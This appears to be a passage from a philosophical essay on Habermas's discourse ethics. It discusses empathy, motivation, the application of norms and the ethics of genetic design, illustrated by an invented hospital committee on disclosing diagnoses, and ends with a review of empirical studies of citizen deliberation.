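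This objection seems right, and it counts against Kohlberg's game of musical chairs, which one person can play with people he has never met. It counts less against Habermas, who has concrete others take part in the discussion. Benhabib herself kept discourse ethics but wanted its participants to talk about needs and relationships as well as rights.

The others must also be able to make themselves understood. Russo reports Iris Marion Young's objection that a contest of arguments favours people who are used to speaking without emotion or personal detail, as women and members of minority cultures often are not. Young wanted storytelling and emotional speech to count as contributions. According to Russo, Habermas never excludes them, but he expects listeners to extract the reasons from a story before they weigh it. Sometimes this works well. If the woman says, "Everyone was suddenly so kind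 to me that I knew I was dying," the committee can extract the reason that concealment often fails to spare patients their dread. But a member who read only that reason in the minutes would have little idea how bad those weeks were, and under (U) he needs to know that too.

Kögler warns that well-meaning listeners can also go wrong, because people who imagine themselves in another's place tend to attribute their own fears and values to the other person. He therefore distinguishes imagining *myself* in your situation from trying to reconstruct how *you* experience it. The immediate kind of empathy at least acknowledges the other as a fellow human being, but the more two people's backgrounds differ, the more they need explanation and reflection. A doctor from the first community who imagines herself in the father's place feels deceived, and she has to ask many questions before she can imagine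 that he might feel looked after.

So far the critics have described something that people can do well or badly and can learn to do better, so if discourse ethics requires nothing more, it requires only a skill.

### Noticing before arguing

Arne Johan Vetlesen, a Norwegian philosopher whose dissertation Habermas supervised, thinks discourse ethics needs more than perspective-taking. *Perception, Empathy, and Judgment* (Vetlesen, 1994) describes moral conduct as a sequence in which a person perceives a situation, judges it and then acts, using both feeling and thinking at each step. Perception comes first because even a person with good judgment can't apply it to suffering he hasn't noticed. On this view discourse ethics begins too late, because it starts when somebody challenges a norm, and by then somebody has already seen that something is wrong.

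Vetlesen tests his view against the Nazi murder of the Jews. Hannah Arendt had attributed the conduct of Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportations, to an inability to think. Vetlesen answers that Eichmann failed above all to feel, because he took no emotional interest in what his work meant for the people he deported. Vetlesen also discusses how ideology and social conditions can "numb" people towards some groups while they still care about others. If so, a person could reason correctly and obey every rule of discussion while feeling nothing for some of the people his conclusions affect.

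The example is an imperfect objection to Habermas, because Eichmann did not discuss the deportations with the people he deported, and the rules of discussion are enough to condemn him for that, whatever he felt. Vetlesen's argument is stronger in ordinary cases, where nobody breaks a rule. Suppose a nurse tells a family that their mother has died, chooses the correct words, answers their questions, and then asks how soon they can clear the bed. She has said nothing false and withheld nothing. Meehan argues that failing to feel what the situation calls for can be as serious a moral failing as doing the wrong thing. She adds that people learn from others to perceive what a situation calls for, much as they learn what a norm means.

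Habermas conceded much of this. In an interview with Torben Hviid Nielsen, included in *Justification and Application*, he said that we experience certain conflicts as moral only if we feel that someone's integrity is under threat. He added that people who are blind to this lack a sense for the suffering of vulnerable creatures. He also called empathy, including empathy across cultural distances, an emotional precondition of ideal role-taking. He denied only that feelings have the last word. So Habermas and Vetlesen agree that people need feeling to notice what is at stake, but they disagree about how much this matters to the theory, which Habermas still wanted to build from the rules and presuppositions of argument.

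But no rule can make people feel passive concern. Alexy's rules govern who may speak and what they may say. The committee could add a rule that all members must consider how the proposal looks to each person affected, and everyone could obey it. If it also required members to be moved by what they find, even willing members might be unable to comply. Kant made a similar point about love, arguing that the feeling cannot be a duty because nobody can love at will. But he thought people could cultivate sympathy indirectly, and he advised them not to avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons.

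The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas put the passive element at the centre of ethics. In his account, another person's face makes me responsible before I have interpreted it or decided anything. Kögler agrees that people must let others address them in this way, but he doubts that the experience is as immediate as Levinas believed. Colonial and racial stereotypes have kept many people from seeing certain faces as making a claim on them. And someone who sees only need in a face may overlook how the other person understands her own life. He may then manage her, as the uncle does when he decides out of tenderness what his relative can bear. Concern by itself is therefore neither reliable nor fair, and Kögler wants people to reflect on it and let the other person answer back.

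### Does arguing already require concern?

Mattias Iser tries to close the gap with Habermas's own method. He holds that people who argue about norms already owe one another an effort to understand, whether or not they feel any concern. His argument begins with a performative contradiction. A committee cannot coherently report that it reached a legitimate agreement but was unwilling to understand what the woman was saying. If members refuse to follow her argument, they exclude it as effectively as if they had kept her from presenting it.

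Following a scientific argument requires no empathy. Astronomers who ask whether the earth circles the sun must follow the equations, Iser says, but they can ignore how the pope feels about the answer. Moral arguments, however, concern how to reconcile conflicting interests. To follow one, you must understand the interests behind it, which requires seeing what they mean to the person who has them, given her values and perhaps her life history. Iser concludes that everyone in a practical discourse has a duty to try as hard as possible to understand the others' claims and to improve the abilities they need to do so.

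He calls this a duty of virtue in Kant's sense, one that prescribes an aim without fixing how much a person must do to fulfil it. Nobody can check from outside whether a listener has tried hard enough. A man who is bad at understanding others but works at it does not contradict himself, but he does if he thinks his inability is all right, because he then treats the others' interests as though they did not matter.

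Iser prefers reflective sensitivity over immediate empathy. People's feelings express evaluations that they often learned as children, so a stranger in a close-knit group can seem cold only because she learned different ones. Some of the nurses may take the sons' silence at the bedside for indifference. A sensitive nurse would notice her own dislike, ask where it comes from, and find out what the silence means in this family. Iser still wants her to feel, and he hopes that people can become attached to openness and fairness themselves, so that ignoring someone's interests makes them ashamed or angry.

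Iser's derivation depends on the premise that norms exist to reconcile conflicting interests, which Rehg also needed and which the uncle could reject. Even if we grant it, Iser has shown only that people must try to understand one another's interests, not that they must give them weight. A skilled interrogator can understand very well what a prisoner fears and give it no weight. Iser expects participants who understand the others' claims better to be more willing to see their own in proportion. That is probably true of people who already care somewhat about the others, but it need not be true of the interrogator. When Iser says that the complacent man denies that the others' interests count, he presupposes that they do count. This premise about what people owe one another is reasonable, but it does not follow from the aim of getting arguments right.

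Other philosophers would say that principle can supply the missing weight without feeling. A judge can award damages for pain without sharing it, and a participant can give everyone's interests equal weight because (U) requires it. In 2002 the philosopher Jeanette Kennett made such a case by pointing to autistic people who have trouble telling what others feel but are scrupulous about fairness and about not doing harm. She argued that their moral concern comes from taking reasons seriously. Her evidence is less decisive than it seems, because many autistic people feel strongly for others once they know that something is wrong. They may lack some skill in perspective-taking but none of the concern. Still, the judge's example is hard to dismiss, because a person of principle can weigh an interest without being moved once someone has described it fully and accurately.

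This reply works only if somebody has described the interest fully and accurately. When the people affected take part in the discussion, they will often do this themselves. When they are absent, frightened or unable to put their situation into words, someone else has to notice what has been left out, and the principled judge has no particular reason to look for it. So discourse ethics seems to need passive concern, but only in enough of the participants to bring everything relevant into the discussion. Habermas's requirement of sensitivity "by everyone to everyone else" is reasonable if it refers to attention, but it is stronger than the procedure needs if it refers to feelings.

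### A skill or a way of living?

People can acquire a competence without accepting any view about how to live, and can then use it as they like. Literacy is a competence in this sense, and perspective-taking mostly is too, since people can use it to swindle others as well as to help them. If (U) required only this skill, the requirement would be like needing training and patience to follow a proof.

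Passive concern is harder to classify. It is more than a skill, because what moves people is part of what they value. But it isn't a plan of life either, since a monk and a soldier may both be unable to walk past a crying child. It was also recognised long before modern Europe. In the fourth century BCE, the Chinese philosopher Mencius argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, with no thought of reward or reputation. Meehan asks whether a theory of justice can avoid presupposing a particular notion of the good, and answers "both yes and no". Such a theory need not favour one way of life, but those who hold it must at least value universality. Similarly, nearly every tradition has a place for concern, but traditions disagree about how far people should trust it and to whom they should extend it.

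The Stoics trusted it very little. Epictetus advised his students to sympathize in words with someone who is weeping, and even to groan along with him, but not to groan inwardly. He thought that distress comes from the false belief that something outside our control is bad for us. A Stoic could easily serve on the hospital's committee if he only had to understand people and weigh their interests equally. Stoics regarded all people as fellow citizens, and many of them took their duties to others seriously. But if he also had to let the woman's dread affect him, he would give up an independence he had spent years acquiring. Even without that demand, he would have to count her dread as she experiences it, although he believes it rests on a mistake.

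Someone who holds a strict ethics of roles seldom has trouble feeling for others. The uncle may suffer with his sick relative more than anyone else at the meeting, but he objects to putting himself in her place. He thinks an elder ought to see an illness differently from a young woman because he has to look after the whole family. To him, asking how he would decide in her position is like asking a judge how he would rule if he were the defendant. He can imagine being in her position, but he cannot accept that the result should have authority over him, since his own position would then give him no special say.

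Loyalty to one's own group creates another difficulty. A man who would give his last money to a cousin has plenty of passive concern, but Batson's experiment suggests that people with strong feelings for one person may need to hold them back to be fair to others. McCarthy quotes Habermas's description of premodern solidarity, in which "fellowship is entwined with followership" and people must be ready to sacrifice themselves for the collective. Habermas thought solidarity could accompany justice only once it was no longer restricted to one group. The loyal man may feel that this dilutes his concern more than it extends it, because he values his cousin's claim on him partly for being one that strangers do not have.

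Pierce (2018), in *Justice without Solidarity?*, recalls Habermas's earlier claim that justice and solidarity complement each other. In his later writings on European unity, Habermas relied instead on a purely political solidarity among citizens, which does not require them to feel close. The loyal man could accept this more easily. But citizens can honour their political commitments without being especially alert to one another's suffering, so it is doubtful whether this thinner solidarity could supply the sensitivity that Habermas had once considered indispensable.

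These burdens are unequal, so the requirement of concern counts further against neutrality of demands. Whether it also counts against neutrality of justification depends on the reason for it. If the committee wants members with concern because it would otherwise overlook relevant facts, it has made no judgement about how to live. The Stoic can accept that reason and let someone else look for those facts. But if the committee wants such members because it thinks people who aren't moved by suffering live badly, it has judged against the Stoic's way of life.

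### The doctor who is not moved

Suppose one of the doctors on the committee follows the rules scrupulously but is indifferent to the patients. He never interrupts, he says what he believes, and he changes his mind when someone gives him a better argument. When the woman describes her weeks in the ward, he listens closely and can report what she said more accurately than anyone else. He gives her interest the same weight as anyone else's, but her story doesn't move him, and he doesn't think it should.

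He has broken no rule, and his agreement counts as much as anyone's under (D). Iser could accuse him of contradicting himself if he made no effort to understand her, but he understands her very well. His indifference probably does the committee little harm in her case, since she speaks for herself and he takes what she says into account.

The father is not at the meeting, and the committee is drafting a rule for patients who, like him, have said nothing. Another doctor mentions that the father used to ask every morning when he could go home, and that last week he stopped asking. She found this hard to watch, and she wonders whether he has guessed. The indifferent doctor also saw him on those mornings and recorded how he was eating and sleeping. He left out the change because it never occurred to him that anyone would need to know about it. The presuppositions of argumentation require the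 committee not to exclude anybody who could make a relevant contribution, but it cannot consider an observation that nobody made. One such doctor does no harm among attentive colleagues, but a committee made up entirely of such doctors could follow every rule, agree unanimously, and never learn that it had overlooked something.

In *Habermas and the other of justice*, first published in 1994, Honneth (2022) builds on Levinas and Jacques Derrida to argue that equal treatment needs a counterpart, a concern for another person that is always in tension with justice and solidarity as Habermas understands them. The second doctor's unease is an example. The father is too ill to argue or to return her concern, and she gives him more attention than an equal share would allow. Other patients could fairly complain if she always did so.

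The committee can ask the indifferent doctor to spend more time at bedsides, listen to what families say about their customs, and consider what a patient may not be saying. He can choose to do all of this, whether or not it changes what he feels. The committee would go too far if it told him that a better person would have been upset. He may have good reasons for his detachment, and some patients will be glad to have a doctor who doesn't show his feelings.

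His colleague may have misread the father. She is afraid of dying alone and may be attributing that fear to him, but he may have stopped asking because he is content to let his sons take care of things. Habermas and Kögler would both want her to check her impression with him. Asking him, however, would reveal that there is something to ask about, and the committee has met to decide whether doctors may reveal that.

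## Acting on the agreement: the way of life it needs

Suppose the committee agrees, for reasons that persuade every member, that doctors must tell patients their diagnosis if they ask for it and must not force it on those who refuse it. One member is a senior doctor who trained in a hospital where staff always spoke to the eldest son first. He argued against the rule for months, then changed his mind and voted for it. A week later, a patient asks him whether her illness is serious. He pats her hand and says they will talk when her son arrives.

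He still believes in the rule, and on the way home he is ashamed of himself. The discussion convinced him of what he ought to do, but it did not make him do it.

### The weak force of good reasons

Habermas admits that his theory makes this problem worse. People who expected God to judge them had a strong motive to do right, because their salvation depended on it. In 1998 Habermas wrote that nothing secular can replace the hope of salvation, and that separating morality from the good life therefore leads to a "motivational deficit". Discourse ethics adds to this deficit because it places moral judgement in a special kind of discussion, which people then leave to return to everyday life.

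He accepts that good reasons have some effect, as the doctor's bad conscience shows, but different kinds of reasons move people differently. If the doctor has a headache and knows that a pill will relieve it, he already has a motive to take the pill. If he knows that he ought to answer his patient, he knows only that no good argument favours silence, and habit or embarrassment can still keep him silent.

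Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, finds the same complaint in the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard (1813–1855), who thought that the Christians around him knew their duties but did not live by them. Kierkegaard blamed the will rather than a lack of knowledge, and believed that only faith in a forgiving God could connect the demands of morality with a person's concern for his own life. Habermas accepts much of this diagnosis but does not prescribe faith, because he thinks philosophers in a plural society should not tell people what to believe about God. He concludes that moral insights motivate people only if their understanding of themselves joins a concern for their own well-being with an interest in justice. People therefore need some answer to an ethical question, in his sense, before they will reliably act on their answers to moral ones.

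### Upbringing, institutions and law

This is what Habermas meant in 1988 when he said that a universal morality needs a form of life that meets it halfway. Parents and teachers have to raise people whose conscience works when nobody is watching and who can think of themselves as more than the holders of a particular role, so that a doctor can ask what he owes a patient without first asking what an eldest son would expect of him. Institutions have to help too, since Habermas thought universal morality thrives only where law and public life already embody, to some extent, the idea that people may test norms by principles.

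The senior doctor was trained differently. His conscientious teachers taught him to protect patients by talking to relatives, and he became good at it. A younger colleague who practised frank conversations as a student, and watched her seniors hold them, may keep the new rule without much effort, even if she is no better a person than he is.

Law can make up for some of the missing motivation. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), his main work on law, Habermas argues that a legal system relieves individuals of burdens. Legislatures and courts settle which rules hold, sanctions give people a motive to comply, and public bodies carry out duties that nobody could fulfil alone. If a statute gives patients a right to an answer, the doctor may comply because he believes in it or because he fears a lawsuit. The rule then demands less of his character, so people with different convictions can live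 under it. But someone has to pass the statute, and citizens who vote only in their own interest may not bother to protect the dying. Habermas concedes that political theory cannot tell such citizens why they should care about the common good instead of settling for a negotiated truce.

Habermas also calls moral universalism "a historical result". In his account it arose with Rousseau and Kant in a particular kind of society, and it spread because social movements fought for basic rights and partly won them. Without those partial victories, he thinks, the intuitions that discourse ethics is meant to explain would never have become so common. Where people are too poor or oppressed to take part in discussion, somebody must first change their conditions. Habermas asked how anyone could morally justify doing so when the people concerned cannot yet hold the discussion that would justify it. He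 left the question open and said that it was fortunately not urgent in Western societies.

### Deciding which rule fits

A willing doctor also has to recognise when the rule applies. Another patient asks whether he will be home in June for his daughter's wedding. He almost certainly won't be, but it is unclear whether his question counts as asking for his diagnosis. The committee could add a clause on indirect questions, but doctors would then have to decide what counts as one. As Habermas said in 1988, no norm contains the rules for its own application.

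Followers of Aristotle answer that people need good judgement, which they acquire by growing up in a way of life and gaining experience. An experienced doctor, for example, knows what patients mean when they ask about weddings. This is a problem for Habermas because the two communities train their members to interpret the same question differently. One doctor thinks a patient is asking how long he has left, while another thinks he is asking for encouragement. If each doctor follows his own judgement, patients under the same impartial rule will be treated differently depending on who is on duty.

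In *The Sense of Appropriateness*, first published in German in 1988, the Frankfurt law professor Klaus Günther proposed a way to keep the application of norms impartial. He separates discussions that justify a norm, where being impartial means considering everyone's interests, from discussions that apply norms, where it means considering all the features of the situation. A justified norm holds only *prima facie*, that is, unless another valid norm fits the case better. People therefore have to describe the case as fully as they can, find every valid norm that might apply, and look for an interpretation under which those norms fit together. They cannot do this in advance, because foreseeing every case would take unlimited time and knowledge.

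The patient who asks about the wedding has asked about a date but not about his illness. He also made his will last week, and his daughter could still hold the wedding earlier. At least three norms apply: doctors must answer patients who ask, must not force a diagnosis on anyone, and must not deceive. A doctor who gives him the full prognosis may break the second norm, and one who says "We'll see" probably breaks the third. She could instead tell him that June is doubtful and ask whether he would like to know more. This would satisfy all three norms and leave him time to talk to his daughter.

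Günther's method works well here, partly because someone noticed the will. Nothing in a situation marks which features are relevant, and a doctor from the second community might think it more important that the daughter has asked to hear first. Günther could answer that anyone may point out a feature the others have missed. That helps a committee with time to talk more than it helps a doctor alone at a bedside, who can rely only on her own trained attention.

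A case can also reveal that people who agreed on a rule understood it differently. Some members of the committee may have thought that "asks" covers the question about the wedding, while others never imagined that it could. They would then have to reopen the discussion in which they justified the rule, because they had agreed on its wording more than on a norm. Günther can allow for this, but discussions that justify a rule and discussions that apply it will be less separate in practice than he suggests. Those who apply the rule every day will partly decide what it means, guided by habits they learned in one community or the other.

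### The argument about designing children

Up to this point, Habermas could treat the right way of life as outside support that morality needed in order to work but that his theory did not have to recommend. He went further in *The Future of Human Nature*, published in German in 2001. There he considered whether parents should be free to choose their children's genetic traits, a policy that its supporters call liberal eugenics because the state leaves the choice to individuals. He had long held that philosophers should not take sides on how to live, but he now wrote that they can no longer avoid doing so when the self-understanding of everyone who speaks and acts is at stake.

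His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Parents who raise a child convey their expectations in a medium of reasons. The child can eventually answer them, reject what they wanted and make something else of her upbringing.
2. Parents who select a gene for musical talent also express an expectation, but in a form she cannot answer. She can refuse to play, but she cannot undo their choice.
3. If she learns of the choice and resents its purpose, she may stop seeing herself as the "undivided author" of her life.
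4. Children normally grow out of their dependence on their parents. A designed person can never change places with her designer, so she may also stop seeing herself as the equal of earlier generations.
5. People can take full part in a morality of equal respect only if they see themselves as responsible for their own lives and as one another's equals.
6. Genetic design could therefore weaken this morality without violating anyone's rights, since the embryo is not yet a person with full rights.
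7. Moral arguments cannot decide whether to take that risk, because it concerns whether people will go on living morally at all, which Habermas treats as an ethical question for the whole species.
8. Life without any morality would not be worth living. We therefore have a reason to protect the self-understanding that supports morality, and to reject genetic design for enhancement.

Habermas makes an exception for preventing extreme suffering, because parents may then assume that their child would consent.

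Steps 3 and 4 are predictions about how people will feel, and they may be wrong. Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy objected that nobody chooses her own genes, so it is hard to see why her moral status should depend on whether those genes came from chance or from a designer. Dieter Birnbacher pointed to people conceived by in vitro fertilization, whom others accept as equals. Habermas replied that he feared the designed person would think less of herself, however well others treated her, not that others would discriminate against her. Yet he also asked why people should not get used to genetic design and say "so what?", as they got used to the ideas of Copernicus and Darwin.

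Upbringing also posed a problem for Habermas. Parents who make a small child practise the violin for hours may shape her life as irreversibly as a gene would, and she cannot consent to that either. He accepted the comparison and said such training deserves the same criticism. His reply is consistent, but it weakens the contrast between steps 1 and 2, because the danger then seems to lie in any influence that a person can never respond to or revise, genetic or not.

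### Can everyone share this picture of humanity?

Steps 7 and 8 matter more for neutrality because they appear to make morality depend on a view about how to live. *Ruptured formalism*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*, describes this as a break with Habermas's earlier position. He had been moving towards the modest view that discourse ethics needs some suitable ethical self-understanding, but that philosophers must describe it formally enough to leave its content open. Now he defended a particular self-understanding. Rainer Forst, who had discussed the text with him, also thought he was needlessly abandoning a morality of duty. Habermas mentions Forst's "ingenious arguments" in a note, but he kept the step.

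He replies that everyone can share this ethical view, because it concerns what it means to be human. He thinks the great religions and the humanist traditions describe human beings in very different ways but converge on a minimal self-understanding that fits a morality of equal respect.

How plausible this is depends on how much the minimum contains. Believers who think they owe their lives to God can accept Habermas's concern about authorship, since he objects only to control by another human being. The second community at the hospital would find it harder, because its members believe that a fatal illness happens to a family, and many of them would say the same of marriage or a career. They may not want to be the undivided authors of their lives. If the committee used that ideal as a reason, it would be siding with the first community. Both communities would probably accept a thinner ideal,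 on which people can respond to reasons and answer for what they do, but it gives less support to Habermas's case against genetic design. He expects reasonable people to go on disagreeing about the ethics of the species.

Step 8 also proves less than Habermas needs. To show what a life without morality would lack, he lists obligation and guilt, reproach and forgiveness, respect and solidarity. The uncle's family has all of these, together with a firm belief that the young should not question the old. The list gives us a good reason to want some morality, but no particular reason to want an egalitarian one. Habermas could add that only an egalitarian morality offers common ground to people with different worldviews, but this repeats his argument from modernization, which applies only to people who want such common ground.

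Habermas also defends his position by arguing that people can justify equal respect by reasons alone, so its validity doesn't come from the ethics of the species, which only helps to stabilise it. The philosopher Robert Spaemann thought instead that morality and metaphysics justify each other in a circle. Habermas rejected this because it would tie human rights to one worldview, and people with other worldviews would then lose their reason to accept those rights.

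### Back to Kant and Hegel

In his June 2019 lecture "Once again", Habermas returned to the quarrel between morality and ethical life, without bringing in the human species. He granted Hegel that, seen from outside, most people behave morally and obey the law reliably only when they share a way of life and trust one another to some degree. Even the founders of a constitution need some trust before they can say "we". But for Habermas this finding is about how societies hold together and gives the woman who wants her diagnosis no reason to ask for less.

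He then used Marx against Hegel. A custom can look harmonious because people with power over others have kept objections from circulating. The silence in the woman's family could mean that its members agree, or that nobody has dared to object. A stable way of life is therefore weak evidence that its norms are just.

In the lecture, the supporting way of life also no longer has to come first. In 1988 Habermas wrote as though upbringing and institutions already had to support morality. In 2019 he argued that people can create a new ethical life by protesting against injustice. Laws and officials cannot create a political culture in which very different citizens trust one another, but such a culture can grow as a by-product when citizens struggle together over shared problems. If the woman's complaint leads both communities to spend a year working out a rule, they may trust each other more by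 the end.

This makes the theory less dependent on a European inheritance, because protest can begin anywhere. It doesn't guarantee that trust will follow, and Habermas himself said that the democratic practice that should generate solidarity was drying up. It also doesn't make the process neutral in its effects, since the new culture will displace parts of the old ones.

### Premise, enabling condition and cause

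Critics and defenders of Habermas often misunderstand each other because "depends on" can mean several things. Suppose an astronomer concludes that a planet has moons. Her *premises* are the observations she argues from, and if they are false, her conclusion loses its support. Her telescope is an *enabling condition* because she could not have reached the conclusion without it, but she doesn't argue from the claim that telescopes are good. The *cause* of her interest may be a grandfather who showed her the night sky, but forgetting him would not weaken her case.

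If the argument for a procedure has a conception of the good life as a premise, its justification is not neutral. What caused people to accept the procedure usually doesn't affect its justification. Universalism, for example, may have spread because of European revolutions and still be right. But the cause matters when someone offers people's agreement as evidence for the procedure. Habermas expected people to accept (U) partly because its results match their convictions about human rights. If their schooling would have produced those convictions whether or not they were correct, the match is weak evidence for (U).

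Enabling conditions first affect neutrality of demands, and the fewer ways of life supply these conditions, the less neutral the demands are. Neutrality of justification also comes into question when somebody sets out to produce the conditions, through schools or laws, and has to give a reason. "You agreed to this rule, and you will need practice to keep it" is a reason that does not rely on a view of the good life.

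Habermas's ethics of the species plays more than one of these roles. In his account of equal respect, it is an enabling condition, since it keeps people willing to be moral but does not show that any norm is valid. In his argument against genetic design, it is a premise. Without the claim that people should understand themselves as authors of their own lives, that argument gives no reason against the parents' choice. His case for restricting enhancement is therefore not neutral, and he comes close to saying so when he grants that it lacks the force of a strictly moral argument. The procedure for testing norms can still be neutral, provided that nobody cites the ethics of the species as a reason for using it.

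### Staff trained in another custom

The senior doctor stayed silent because of his training, but that training is not an argument against the rule, and he doesn't claim it is. He lacks an enabling condition, which the hospital can supply by letting him practise the conversation with an actor, sending a colleague with him on the evening round, and asking nurses to note when a patient has asked. It might also discipline doctors who evade the question, though fear of punishment would probably make him blunt at first and honest only later.

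Some doctors from the first community need training too. One has told patients the truth for thirty years and has to learn not to tell those who have clearly said they don't want to know, as he still occasionally does. Since both doctors accepted the rule, the hospital can use it to justify their training without claiming that a death with full knowledge is better or worse than a sheltered one. But the training is not equally hard for them, because one has to interrupt a habit while the other has to speak to a stranger about something he learned to discuss only with the family.

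New staff are a harder case because the hospital trains them before they have accepted anything. The committee then faces a small version of the question that Habermas left open in 1988, because it is trying to form the people who will later agree with it. If the training leaves young doctors unable to imagine why anyone would speak to the son first, their agreement will be poor evidence that the rule is right.

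Habermas's worry about designed children suggests a partial answer. He thought an upbringing acceptable only if the child can later respond to it. The hospital can likewise teach new doctors how to follow the rule, explain the custom it replaced and people's reasons for that custom, and let them reopen the question. This too favours people who are comfortable with questioning. But a doctor who is not can still do the job and leave the questioning to others, as long as nobody treats his silence as agreement.

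After a year, the senior doctor answers patients without looking for their sons. He trained only for his work, but he has the same habits at home, and his own father is getting old. Although the committee's rule doesn't apply in his father's house, he may find he can no longer keep silent there as easily as his brothers do.

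## What studies of real deliberation show

The hospital's committee is imaginary, and its members' feelings and words were invented to suit the argument. But since the 1990s researchers have brought real citizens together to discuss subjects such as immigration and assisted dying, and have recorded whether and how their opinions changed. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, describes this wave as mainly European and its evaluation as still in its infancy. The results can still help with two questions that philosophers have mostly argued about from examples: whether people need empathy before they deliberate or acquire it by deliberating, and whether the norms of deliberation favour some ways of speaking over others.

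Studies of real deliberation bear mainly on neutrality of demands, since they can show who comes, who speaks and whom the others answer. They can't show whether the ideal procedure is justified. A meeting in which three men do all the talking doesn't refute Habermas, who knew that actual meetings fall short of his presuppositions, and a friendly meeting doesn't prove him right, because people can agree warmly on an unjust rule. Even if only empathetic people turned out to deliberate well, empathy would be an enabling condition, and Habermas could still say that no argument for a norm relies on it.

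### Does deliberation need empathy or produce it?

*Empathy in a Citizen Deliberation Experiment* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä 2017) reports on 207 people from the Turku region of Finland who each spent a day in 2012 discussing immigration. The researchers had surveyed a random sample of residents, left out those with middling views, and divided the rest into supporters and opponents of immigration. They then randomly assigned people either to like-minded groups or to mixed groups of four supporters and four opponents. Each group talked for about four hours with a moderator, who read out rules about justifying one's opinions and staying open to other people's. A control group of 369 only filled in questionnaires.

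The researchers measured two kinds of empathy on scales from 0 to 1. For general empathy, they asked people whether, for instance, they try to imagine themselves in someone's position before judging that person. This score did not change. For empathy towards immigrants, they asked whether people in the immigration debate should put themselves in immigrants' position, and the average score rose from 0.55 to 0.58. It rose most among opponents of immigration in mixed groups, from 0.39 to 0.47. Opponents who talked only to one another gained less, but the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. The control group's score did not change.

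So a day of discussion seems to have produced a little empathy of a specific kind. It is less clear what the second scale measures. On one of its three items, participants lost points if they agreed that the debate should primarily consider the viewpoint of Finns. A man who would give his last money to a refugee he had met, but who thinks a country owes more to its own citizens, would therefore look unempathetic. Yet his answer expresses a view about what he owes to whom, which is one of the questions deliberation is supposed to settle. Grönlund and colleagues also point out that the scale covers only perspective-taking. A participant might have become more willing to listen to immigrants because he hoped to reduce the risk of terrorism.

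General empathy hardly differed between the people who came and those who didn't, which gives little support to the idea that only unusually empathetic people are willing to deliberate. But more opponents than supporters stayed away (97 of the 183 invited, against 62 of 183). The absent opponents had also been less willing to consider immigrants' perspectives than the opponents who came (0.34 against 0.41). In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) used the same experiment and found that participants whose views hardened had similar affective profiles to those whose views softened, so feelings do not seem to explain who changed.

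In *Empathy and Political Reasoning* (2025), the political scientist Lala Muradova reports an online experiment in Britain that tested how empathy affects people's reasoning about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Some participants wrote about the thoughts and feelings of a person who disagreed with them, while others met the same disagreement without that instruction. Muradova then scored how many sides of the issue participants considered when they explained their own position. Those who had imagined their opponent's thoughts and feelings scored 0.13 standard deviations higher. This is a small effect, meaning that a randomly chosen person from this group would give a more many-sided answer than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 54 percent of the time. Their opinions on basic income did not shift.

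Muradova also tested the effect of discussion in two studies, both about assisted dying. In Belgium, 74 international students discussed the issue in small groups, and their reasoning took in more sides afterwards, by 0.43 standard deviations. She had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from answering the same question a second time. In a British laboratory, she compared 37 people who read a balanced article and then discussed it, 59 who only read it, and 31 who did neither. The first two groups reported more reflection than the third, by 0.59 and 0.50 standard deviations respectively. With so few people, she could not distinguish the effect of discussion from that of reading.

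A third experiment, with 215 people in Britain and 208 in Chile, tested the effect of exposure to an opposing view without discussion. Participants read about a couple who either shared or opposed their view of basic income, and the opposing view made no detectable difference to their reasoning in either country. Muradova takes this as a hint that discussion works through emotion. The evidence for this is weak, because people in her laboratory who only read an article did nearly as well as those who met for discussion.

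According to Pacific Standard's *Considering Your Opponent’s Perspective Isn’t Likely to Change Your View*, psychologists led by Rhia Catapano found that adopting a political opponent's point of view can also make people firmer in their own. The team suggested that people invent arguments from values they attribute to the opponent but do not share, and then find those arguments unconvincing. If this is right, the remedy is to let the opponent speak, as Habermas recommends.

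None of these researchers varied people's empathy before having them deliberate, so whether deliberation depends on prior empathy remains open. They found that ordinary people, with whatever empathy they bring, can become somewhat more willing to consider another group's position.

### A weekend in Dallas

In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report much larger changes. In September 2019 they gathered 526 American voters for a long weekend called "America in One Room". It was a Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, talks in moderated groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and answers the questionnaire again confidentially. Another 844 voters answered the questions without attending.

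The two parties had been sharply opposed on 26 of the 47 proposals. Stanford News (2021) reports that they moved closer on 22 of these, significantly on 19. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, while Democrats, most of whom already opposed the idea, became more opposed. Republican support for protecting immigrants whose parents had brought them to the country illegally as children rose from 36 to 61 percent. Democrats' average support for requiring all cars, trucks and buses to produce no carbon emissions fell from 6.9 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale, while Republican opposition hardly changed.

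Most of the shift on immigration was among Republicans, and the Finnish participants also became more tolerant of immigration on average. A sceptical Republican might suspect that such events favour one side. The shift alone does not show whether this is true, because people may have changed their minds after hearing better arguments for the first time, or because the briefing or the mix of participants tilted the discussion. The design of the event is better evidence. In Dallas, an advisory committee with differing views vetted the material, and nobody had to declare a position in front of the group, which removes much of the pressure to conform. But participants were not asked to find a norm that all could accept, so the weekend tested something less demanding than practical discourse.

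Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, told Stanford News that the participants developed empathy as they got to know one another. The questionnaires measured something slightly different, how warmly each party felt about the other, and this did improve. Fishkin and colleagues explain the improvement with the psychologist Gordon Allport's hypothesis that prejudice declines when groups meet as equals and cooperate on a common task with institutional support. If they are right, some of the change came from spending a weekend together and would have occurred with less argument.

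Participants seem to have eventually gone back to their old views, although they became more engaged in civic life (PolicyEd, 2022). Lerner, Siu, Bradburn, Fishkin and another colleague compared the participants with the control group about a year later and found differences in political engagement and in how they voted.

### Calm argument as one style among others

All these organisers asked people to give reasons and listen politely, and some critics think that this request already favours certain people. In "Against Deliberation", the American political scientist Lynn Sanders (1997) argued that people who have learned to speak in calm and general terms seem to be deliberating already, while others seem to still need to learn how. Listeners also take some speakers more seriously because of who they are, however good the others' arguments may be. And if a discussion seems to go smoothly,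 observers may infer that the participants respect one another when some have given up. Sanders proposed starting with testimony, in which people describe how they see things without first having to appeal to what everyone shares.

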